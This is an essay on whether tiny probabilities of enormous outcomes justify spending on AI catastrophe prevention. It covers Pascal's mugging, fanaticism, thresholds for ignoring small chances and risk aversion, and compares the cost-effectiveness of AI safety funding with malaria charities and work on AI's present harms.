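Expected value weights each outcome by its probability, and few people object when that probability is one in a hundred. But philosophers have found cases in which anyone who follows this rule must hand their money to an obvious liar, and some critics think the argument for preparing for a fast takeoff works the same way.

### The mugger's arithmetic

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you pay five dollars. The carets are shorthand for numbers too big to write out. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. We might put the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at a decimal point, followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1.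 Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction barely reduces it, so the expected deaths vastly outweigh the five dollars.

The name refers to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. Infinity is known to cause trouble in arithmetic, and the mugger example shows that large finite numbers can cause it too. One reader objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a slight imbalance between the two probabilities would determine whether to pay.

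*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gave the story manageable numbers. An unarmed mugger offers to repay Pascal tenfold tomorrow if he hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that he would, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal answers that the bigger promise is less believable, which is a good reply to most swindlers. The mugger then claims magic powers that let him deliver any reward. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal hands it over because the expected return is 100 happy days.

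The economist Robin Hanson generalized Pascal's first answer into a "leverage penalty". Very few people can be able to decide the fate of *N* others, so the probability that you are one of them should shrink as *N* grows. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead people to dismiss claims of such influence even when they are probable enough to take seriously.

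A satirical forum post applies the mugger's arithmetic to AI. It borrows an estimate by Bostrom that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> lives, and supposes that rushing to build friendly AI has a 1-in-10<sup>40</sup> chance of securing them:

10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−40</sup> = 10<sup>12</sup>

That is as good as saving a trillion people, more than a hundred times the number now alive. At $3,000 a life, it justifies spending $3 quadrillion, or more than twenty years of world output. The post's author then claims at least a 1-in-10<sup>48</sup> chance of personally building friendly AI within twenty years, for $1 million a year. By the same arithmetic, that chance is worth 10,000 lives, or $30 million. The work would cost at most $20 million, so by this reasoning donors should fund it.

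The least well-supported number here is the probability of 10<sup>−40</sup>. A fair coin has about that chance of landing heads 133 times in a row, which we know because we know how coins behave. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates small probabilities like the coin's from those that only express how unsure someone is. Nobody has evidence to distinguish a 1-in-10<sup>40</sup> chance of saving the future from a 1-in-10<sup>44</sup> chance, yet using the second instead of the first cuts the expected number of lives saved from a trillion to 100 million.

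We may not even know whether an action helps or harms. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving, largely because of the danger from nanotechnology, and wanted advanced AI built quickly to prevent a disaster. With 10<sup>52</sup> lives at stake, a tiny chance that hurrying helps would justify hurrying, unless delay had a slightly larger chance of helping. If we can't tell from the evidence which chance is larger, we can't use expected value to decide whether to hurry.

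### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why it is hard to defend multiplying probabilities by values as usual, but stopping when the probabilities get absurdly small. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9 percent of the time. You accept, and he offers ten times as many years again if you let him reduce the chance by another thousandth. He keeps making offers like this for an hour.

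| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10<sup>4,603</sup> | 1% |
| 13,809 | 10<sup>13,809</sup> | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | Less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and hardly changes the risk, so each one looks excellent. But a person who accepts all of them has swapped a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night.

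Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond, none of them attractive. *Recklessness* means accepting every trade, which implies that any guaranteed good is worse than a tiny chance of a big enough prize. Other philosophers call nearly the same view *fanaticism*. *Timidity* means refusing at least one trade and holding that no increase in the prize could make up for that slight drop in probability. The third is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who does that can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last.

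Most people's instinct is to be timid, but timidity has strange consequences even where no probability is tiny. Suppose a raffle has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might think this at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose a new machine saves 10,000 people when it works, but fails one time in a hundred and then saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. The next machine fails just as often, but saves 100,000 people when it works and 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10<sup>1,003</sup> people when it works and nobody when it fails. The raffle now gives a 9.9 percent chance of saving that many people, which the timid person thought no better than the original raffle, so they have to say that at least one of the changes wasn't an improvement.

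### The case for fanaticism, and a reply

Some philosophers conclude that we should accept fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, considers a donor with $2,000 who can save one person from malaria for certain or pay for speculative physics research. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, of one day allowing infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but distrusts that intuition because people judge small chances badly. In one experiment, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

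Wilkinson offers an argument based on the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism, and so thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving people is no better than saving one life for certain, however many people it would save. Suppose they also care about the total good in the world, past and present, and are hugely unsure how good life was in the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. Saving one life for certain adds one to the total, so it lifts the total to a given level only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by less than one life. If the uncertainty covers billions of lives, the chance of that is below one in a billion. The long shot has a one-in-a-billion chance of lifting the total past that level from almost anywhere below it.

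If the uncertainty has the right shape, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching every level of total value. Nearly all decision theorists agree that such an option is better, a principle called stochastic dominance. So the person who rejects fanaticism must prefer the long shot for now. But if archaeologists ever settled how good life was in the Indus Valley, the person would stop preferring it, whatever they had found. It seems irrational to hold a preference that you know any discovery would overturn.

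Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics have the same problem. In one game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and saves 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected number is infinite. A fanatic who uses expected value therefore thinks that playing the game is better than any result it could produce. A second game, with its own coin, saves one more life for each result (3, 5, 9, and so on), so it is obviously better than the first. But once the fanatic has played the second game and saved, say, 17 people, they'll wish they had the unplayed first game instead, and they know in advance that they'll feel this way whatever the result.

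Fanatics who don't use expected value face the same problem, because Russell constructs a similar game for every version of the view. The principles behind Wilkinson's argument contradict one another, so they can't establish fanaticism. An argument for fanaticism does work if the principles are limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but it's hard to explain why they should hold only for those gambles. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Rejecting it is also difficult, since Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that the intuitions against it, taken in full generality, conflict with three other very plausible principles. Any case for AI safety that needs fanaticism therefore depends on an unsolved problem in philosophy.

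### Ignoring tiny chances

The oldest solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714, and *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) defends it. Monton argues from the fact that we live only once. A gambler who could play forever would eventually win even at terrible odds, but a person who spends a short life on such bets will almost certainly end up with nothing.

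Nicholas J. J. Smith adds that human reasoning needs some margin of error. He argues that since everyone agrees we may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, we should also be able to ignore those within some small distance of zero. Wilkinson answers that this new rule would need its own margin of error, which would let us ignore outcomes twice as likely, and that repeating the argument would let us ignore outcomes three times as likely and eventually all outcomes.

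Supporters of ignoring very small probabilities disagree widely about how small is small enough. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton's threshold is around 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 200 billion times smaller.

A worse problem is deciding how to divide up the possibilities. In a game described by Pruss (2022), a computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, and you receive that many dollars. If the top number is ten million, you win about $5 million on average and can lose at most one dollar. But each result has a chance below one in ten million, so someone who ignores all chances below one in a million would have nothing left to consider.

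In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that thresholds can't avoid this dependence on how we divide up a risk. An AI catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening within ten years has about a 1-in-365,000 chance on any given day and about 1 in 9 million in any given hour. If we could ignore each hour's risk separately, we could ignore the whole decade's risk, and by the same method we could ignore the risks of car crashes and cancer.

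Beckstead and Thomas suggest ordering the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the most extreme ones at each end, until the ignored probability adds up to the threshold. Dividing an AI catastrophe by the hour in which it happens then makes no difference, because all the hours sit together at the bad end and still add up to 1 percent. But a tiny change in probability at the threshold can still offset an enormous difference in value. If the chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> happy lives fell just below the threshold, it would be no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one happy life.

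Ignoring chances below a threshold can also lead to different decisions for one person and for a crowd, as Kosonen points out in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*. If a food additive saved each of 8 billion people a dollar but gave each of them a separate 1-in-10-million chance of dying, anyone who ignores chances below one in a million would take the dollar. But the additive would kill about 800 people. Since at least one death would be practically certain, a regulator using the same threshold could not ignore the deaths.

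Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith) tries to avoid numerical cut-offs. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, he defends a theory that sorts possibilities by how abnormal they would be, in the sense of needing a special explanation. Winning a lottery isn't abnormal, because some ticket has to win, but a mugger with magic powers would be. The theory therefore handles the mugger well, but it would help less with a fast takeoff, since people who disagree about the takeoff's probability would probably also disagree about whether it needs a special explanation.

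### Bounded value and aversion to risk

Another way to avoid these conclusions is to put an upper limit on value. If 10 billion years of happy life are already nearly as good as life can get, ten times as many can't be worth much extra risk, so the devil's later offers are no longer worth accepting. People who accept such a limit can keep using expected value without paying the mugger.

However, the limit causes trouble in ordinary gambles. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. The first brings 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second brings 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit, the extra second outweighs all the extra years, and the first toss is better. The limit can also make the value of an act depend on what happens elsewhere. If wonderful things happened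 long ago in distant galaxies, the universe may already be near its limit, and then ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

For catastrophes, the limit would have to apply to bad outcomes, which is harder to believe because it would mean that after enough deaths, further deaths hardly matter. Someone could set the limit well beyond 8 billion deaths, which would rule out the mugger's numbers without affecting the usual argument about AI.

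A third approach is to count risk itself as a cost. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory does this by giving bad outcomes more than their share of weight. When there are only two possible outcomes, the value of a gamble is

worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst)

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome. If *r*(*p*) equals *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *p*<sup>2</sup> instead. Let a world without an AI catastrophe score 100 and a world with one score 0. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe lowers the ordinary score from 100 to 99, but it lowers the cautious score to 98.01. Caution nearly doubles the importance of the danger.

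The same formula can also count against preparing. Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million. The gamble's ordinary expected value is two lives, but with *p*<sup>2</sup> it is worth only two millionths of a life, so the formula favors saving the one person. The results differ because ordinary expected value measures how the world turns out, while the formula measures only what the donor's own money achieves. Ordinary expected value seems the better guide, since the people in danger need the catastrophe prevented and have no reason to care whose money does it.

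The result of even the first calculation depends on which outcome is worst. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that some futures may be worse than extinction. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has an 80 percent chance of a good future worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of a terrible one worth −20, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of surviving is 4. With *p*<sup>2</sup>, the value is −20 + 0.64 × 30, or −0.8, which makes extinction preferable. Caution about risk can therefore strengthen the case for preventing extinction, weaken it or reverse it. It also doesn't defeat the mugger, because, as Beckstead and Thomas note, a big enough prize on Buchak's theory is still worth pursuing at any probability above zero, unless value has a limit as well.

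### The economists' version

Economists met a similar problem in climate policy. In 2009 Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. We don't know exactly how much the planet will warm, and we have to estimate even the spread of possibilities from limited data. The resulting probability distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its severity increases. Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption about how much people value money when they have very little, and found that society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to protect the future.

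Suppose an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time people's income halves, as in Jones's model of AI spending, where *θ* is 2. Suppose also that each further halving of the world's income is half as likely as the one before. Then each halving adds twice as much as the last to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, because it has half the probability and four times the value, and the total is infinite. If each halving were only an eighth as likely as the last, the additions would shrink by half each time and the total would be finite. Whether the total is finite therefore depends on how fast probabilities fall as disasters get worse, in a range of disasters that nobody has ever observed.

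The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people regard the loss of everything as infinitely bad. Their behaviour suggests they don't, because they accept small risks of death every day and spend limited amounts on watching for asteroids. The reasoning would also apply to every other disaster with a fat tail, and society can't spend everything it has on each of them.

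Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay without limit. One can cap the loss, but then the answer depends heavily on the cap. Jones's model caps the loss by putting a finite value on the rest of a person's life, so it can't produce an infinite budget however uncertain its other numbers are. The dismal theorem is still a warning that a calculation based on the most likely outcomes can miss most of the danger.

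### Where the AI case falls

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong essay, criticizes the use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes. That usage would cover even the case for fire inspections. The physicist Adrian Kent had a similar dispute in 2000, when a calculation put the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth at no more than 2 in 100,000. Kent (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that many colleagues resisted the point that this bound still allowed about 100,000 expected deaths. That figure counts only people alive at the time, not future generations, and doesn't rely on the magical powers that a Pascal's mugger claims to have.

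The AI case involves three probabilities that people often confuse. The first is the chance of a fast takeoff, or of something close to it. The nearest survey figure is the economists' average of 14 percent for the rapid scenario, and nobody would ignore a chance of that size. The second is the chance that rapid progress happens and leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have occurred. The rough estimate was 0.56 percentage points by 2050, or 1 in 180, which is 56 times Buffon's threshold. On the devil's list of trades, 1 in 180 comes at about number 5,200. The probability for Bostrom's mugger comes near number 36,800, and the forum post's 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> comes past number 92,000.

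The third probability, the chance that a particular actor's effort prevents the catastrophe, is far smaller. Suppose Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion programme for AI safety and governance would remove a hundredth of that 1-in-180 risk. The programme then has about a 1-in-18,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A $5,000 donation is one two-millionth of the programme, so its share of that chance is about 1 in 36 billion.

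| | Whole programme | One donation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $5,000 |
| Chance of preventing the catastrophe | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 36 billion |
| Expected lives saved if it would kill a tenth of humanity | 45,000 | 0.02 |
| Expected lives saved if it would kill everyone | 450,000 | 0.2 |
| Cost per expected life | $22,000 to $220,000 | $22,000 to $220,000 |

The programme and the donation are equally good value. But someone who ignores chances below one in a million would approve the programme and refuse the donation, even if the programme were just two million such donations. Buffon would have ignored both, while Monton's threshold is so low that he would have to consider both.

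### One vote and one donation

Elections raise the same puzzle. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If electing the better candidate would make each of 330 million people better off by $100, the total benefit would be $33 billion. A vote for that candidate would then have an expected value to the country of about $550, which is a good return on an hour spent voting. A citizen who ignores chances this small would need another reason to vote, and if everyone ignored them and had no other reason, nobody would vote.

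Gregory Lewis, a doctor who works on biological risks, has argued that most of the small probabilities people call Pascalian aren't. Voting is one example, and aviation safety is another, since engineers work hard to prevent failures that might occur once in many millions of flights. Seat belts are also a common comparison. The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one isn't fanatical but doubts that this justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a large payoff. People wear seat belts to reduce their overall risk across many journeys. If a belt has a 1-in-10-million chance of saving your life on one journey, it has about a 1-in-200 chance over 50,000 journeys.

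Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that people who ignore tiny probabilities should still give the far future great weight. One difficulty for those who disagree is that many people acting together can prevent a disaster even if each has a negligible chance of making the difference. If they all ignore their own small chance, the disaster happens. It seems better for a donor to ask whether the joint effort is worthwhile and then whether their own share is fair.

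But pooling donations doesn't make success likely. Fifty thousand journeys are separate gambles, so the luck partly evens out over a lifetime, whereas two million donations to AI safety are all bets on the same event. If no fast takeoff happens, or if one turns out well anyway, none of them prevents anything. On the numbers above, even the whole programme has a 99.994 percent chance of making no difference. Monton's point that we live only once therefore applies to governments too, at least for this risk. They can answer that they also pay for defences against asteroids, pandemics and floods, and that the luck evens out somewhat across such programmes. Chevalier roughly estimates that American asteroid spending since 2015 reduced the risk by 1.2 in 100,000. The AI programme's 1 in 18,000 would be nearly five times that.

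Voting is also better understood than AI safety. We know how a vote changes the result, we can estimate from past elections how often the count is close, and a vote for one candidate never helps the other. A donation to AI safety could backfire, because research meant to make AI controllable might also make it more useful and so bring a dangerous system sooner. If a donation is 51 percent likely to lower the risk and 49 percent likely to raise it by the same amount, its expected value is only a fiftieth of what it would be if it were certain to lower the risk. A donor with $5,000 should worry much more about this uncertainty than about the 1 in 36 billion chance. A government faces the same uncertainty, but it can pay people to investigate.

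Kent suggests some checks before trusting the result of multiplying a tiny probability by a huge impact. We should be confident that the probability is at least as high as we say and that we understand how large the impact could be. We should also look for other dangers for which the same calculation gives an equally large result. A government's AI programme can at least attempt these checks. Pascal's mugger fails the first, because we can't be confident that his threat is even as probable as we say, and any number of other strangers could make equally large threats.

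### What the distant future adds

The table of donations leaves out future generations, which matter most to longtermists. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the group of galaxies around ours could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people. According to Russell, even Bostrom's most conservative estimate implied that cutting the risk of extinction by one in 10<sup>24</sup> was better than saving 100,000 lives. Russell adds that such a cut would almost certainly do no good.

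The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned how much is at stake rather than how likely a catastrophe is. If humanity remains in great danger, its future will probably be short, yet advocates often say both that the danger is great and that the future could be astronomically long. If the risk stayed at 17 percent per century, the total that follows from Ord's estimates, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be about 1 in 120 million. For a 50 percent chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to reduce the average risk to about 1 in 14 million per century.

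Thorstad uses a simple model. Let each century that humanity survives be worth *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later centuries alone. Our chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which covers this century and everything expected after it. The gain is

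*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* drops out because a higher *r* gives us more danger to remove now but a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

The stakes are astronomical again if the risk becomes very low after this century. Advocates call this idea the "time of perils". The figures in the table are for 10 billion lives in each century and a measure that removes a hundredth of this century's 17 percent risk.

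| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if we survive this one | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5.9 | 100 million |
| 1% | 100 | 1.7 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 170 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 17 trillion |

If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the same measure saves about 14 million. Counting future generations as well makes it about seven times as valuable if the risk stays high, and more than a million times as valuable under the assumptions in the last row.

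Advocates of work on AI can reply that a superintelligent AI under good control would protect people from later dangers, so surviving the takeoff would itself bring the risk down. Even if there is only a 1 percent chance that later risk falls to one in a million per century, the measure is still worth about 170 billion lives, or 1,700 times what it is worth if the risk stays at 17 percent.

That reply is good as far as it goes, and 1 percent is far higher than the mugger's odds. But the argument now depends on a guess about every future century, and that guess affects the result far more than anything people have measured about AI. The larger the claimed future, the more extreme the guess has to be. At 10 billion lives a century, reaching 10<sup>52</sup> lives would take 10<sup>42</sup> centuries, so the forum post's figure also requires humanity or its successors to grow enormously and stay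 safe while doing it.

An advocate who puts the risk of catastrophe at around 1 percent can argue for programmes like Shulman and Thornley's without appealing to astronomical stakes. Even if the risk of everyone dying were only one in a thousand, and the $10 billion programme cut that risk by a hundredth, each expected life saved would cost $125,000, far less than American agencies will pay to save a statistical life. Only an argument that starts from odds like one in 80 billion has to rely on the distant future.

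The claim that AI safety should come before everything else is harder to defend if we don't count the distant future. At a cost of $22,000 to $220,000 per expected life saved, the programme easily passes the tests American agencies apply to road safety, but its advantage over other ways of saving lives is no longer large enough to make comparing them unnecessary.

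## Comparing preparation with present harms

Critics of spending to prepare for AI catastrophes usually compare those catastrophes with harms that AI is causing now. Criminals already use AI to defraud people and to make sexual images of children. Victims can describe these harms, and governments have long experience of prosecuting fraud and child abuse. A fast takeoff may never happen, and if one does, nobody knows whom it would kill or what would have prevented it. This contrast is the critics' strongest argument, and it holds even if the chance of a takeoff is well above zero.

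### Three complaints

People who call AI safety a distraction may mean that the money would do more good elsewhere, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, or that the talk helps the AI industry. Critics made all three complaints in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

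Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at the AI companies sincerely believe such warnings. His main complaint is that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made those companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time somebody predicts the end of the world. He adds that the doomers have raised perhaps a billion dollars themselves, and that none of the safety work they funded has solved the central problem. Marcus still expects AI to cause deaths and thinks self-regulation by the companies won't be enough, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

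The science writer Philip Ball also thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wants urgent laws on fraud, abuse images, copyright and election deepfakes, and worries that warnings of catastrophe obscure these dangers, intentionally or not. He also suspects that alarm can serve as salesmanship, because saying a technology could end civilisation makes it sound impressive. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate.

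Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI, and that governments should regulate its uses in medicine, commerce or defence separately rather than as one technology. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who warned that debates about new legal regimes shouldn't distract from enforcing the laws we have. Khan doesn't go as far as Lind, though, because she also wrote that governments must pursue new efforts alongside that enforcement.

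None of these writers works out whether the money spent preparing for a fast takeoff would do more good elsewhere, though Marcus comes closest to raising the question. It matters most to a donor or a finance minister, because the answer could be yes even if the warnings don't distract or enrich anyone.

### What a billion dollars has to achieve

Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000. A billion dollars then saves 200,000 people for certain, and that is the opportunity cost of spending it on anything else. To save as many lives on average, a billion dollars spent against a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people has to cut its probability by

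200,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 0.00004

or 0.004 percentage points. The requirement changes with the size of the catastrophe.

| If the catastrophe would kill | $1 billion must cut its probability by | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity (800 million) | 0.025 points | 1 in 4,000 |
| 5 billion people | 0.004 points | 1 in 25,000 |
| Everyone (8 billion) | 0.0025 points | 1 in 40,000 |

It is tempting to say that a billion dollars could surely manage 0.004 points. But by Shulman and Thornley's own figures, their package for all kinds of catastrophe doesn't. Spending $400 billion to remove 0.1 points saves an expected 5 million lives at $80,000 each, or sixteen times the charity's price. Even at their preferred 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. (This leaves out the people that the package's biological measures would save from ordinary pandemics.)

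The package's $10 billion AI programme might do better per dollar. To match the charity, it would have to save 2 million expected lives. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the programme would have to reduce the risk by 0.025 percentage points, about 1/22 of the 0.56 points that rapid progress adds by 2050. If it would kill a tenth of humanity, the programme would have to remove nearly half of the 0.56 points. When we compared the programme with a single donation, we assumed it would remove a hundredth of this added risk, which is too little in either case.

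At the value American agencies put on a life, the same programme had to remove only about 0.0015 percentage points of the risk that 5 billion people die to justify its cost. To match a charity that saves lives for $5,000 each, it has to remove 0.04 percentage points, about 26 times as much. A government that would otherwise build crash barriers can therefore reasonably pay for AI safety, but the choice is much harder for a donor who would otherwise buy malaria nets.

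### A change too small to measure

Researchers can test bed nets by giving them to some villages before others and counting the deaths, but they can't test preparation for an AI catastrophe this way. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that a programme had cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.996 percent would take about 100 million histories of the world with the programme and another 100 million without it.

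Asking forecasters doesn't help either, because the median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament differed by 2.6 percentage points, about 650 times the change we want to detect.

So advocates can't say the evidence shows that preparation is a better use of money than bed nets. They have to defend smaller claims, for instance that a monitoring system catches AI agents that break their instructions, that companies would keep it switched on, and that a catastrophe would begin with the kind of misbehaviour it catches. Researchers can test whether the system catches misbehaving agents, but whether a catastrophe would begin that way is mostly a matter of argument.

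The critics' objection about measurement also fails, because an effect too small to measure can still be larger than 0.004 points. They appeal to good evidence, but there is much more of it for bed nets than for work on AI's present harms. *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, from the Mellon Foundation, describes grants for holding technology companies accountable for economic harm, helping journalists report on AI and advising colleges on how to adopt it. These may all be good grants, but it would be very hard to say how much harm each dollar prevents. Even when the police know exactly who lost money to a scam, they may be unable to stop a scammer in another country. A donor who insists on measured results should probably give to the malaria charity rather than to either kind of AI work.

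### Where the next dollar goes

Donors can only decide what to do with the money they have left, not whether the field as a whole was worth funding. Suppose the first billion dollars spent on AI safety removed 0.02 points of risk and the second would remove 0.002. The average of 0.011 points per billion is well above the 0.004 needed to match the charity, but the second billion falls below that threshold and would do more good at the charity. Advocates who point to the field's past successes and critics who point to its past failures both overlook what the next billion would achieve.

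Current spending therefore matters. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this work reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and training people for the field, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The table adds up the figures for the 13 funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). For present harms, it uses Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations described in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

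| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI safety, 13 funders, 2025 | About $570 million |
| AI safety, the same funders, expected in 2026 | About $1.85 billion |
| AI's effects on work, democracy, education and the arts (Humanity AI) | $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year |

The AI safety totals are rough. Several entries are guesses, some money appears twice because one funder gives to another, and the list leaves out what AI companies and governments spend themselves. Humanity AI is also only one initiative. Police, courts and regulators do most of the work against fraud and discrimination, and their budgets rarely list AI spending separately.

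Still, the gap is about 18 to 1, which weakens a common argument for funding AI safety. Advocates have often said that it deserved money partly because it was neglected, so even a small donation could pay for something important that nobody else would fund. If each doubling of the budget removes the same amount of risk, a dollar added to $1.85 billion reduces risk by about 1/18 as much as a dollar added to $100 million, the upper limit of Shulman and Thornley's estimate of yearly spending. Among charitable foundations that fund work on AI, present harms may now be the neglected cause.

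That rule about doublings is only an assumption, and returns could fall more slowly if the danger is closer or the researchers are better than they were. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to grow, so money now is worth more than the same money in two years. But it reports that staff time is its main constraint and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals because it didn't have enough staff to run the call while looking for projects nobody had proposed. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Good grants can be made quickly, but a funder that triples its budget in a year with too few staff will probably make some poor ones. A capable person who joins the field may now add more than another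 large donation.

Returns are falling at the health charities too. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its gift for the year to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that GiveWell has lowered its minimum standard from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. If saving a life cost $5,000 at the old standard, it would cost about $6,700 at the new one. At that price, $1 billion would save 150,000 people, and preparation would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.003 points to match it.

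The same donors have therefore greatly increased their giving to both causes in the same year. This counts against the idea that AI safety has been shrinking the malaria budget, but there is still an opportunity cost, because the billion dollars for AI could have gone to GiveWell instead.

### Do the warnings distract people?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a reply, Price quotes the editorial's contrast between fearmongering and serious discussion of "actual risks". That wording is unfair to people who worry about future catastrophe, since a house that has never caught fire still has an actual risk of fire. But the editorial's practical claim, that talk of future catastrophe crowds out discussion of present risks, is testable.

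Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. A control group saw no headlines, and everyone else saw five news headlines with opening lines, either all about AI destroying humanity, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

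The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm.

One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The larger third experiment found no such drop. The paper's title slightly overstates the finding, and Hoes was more accurate when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term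 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

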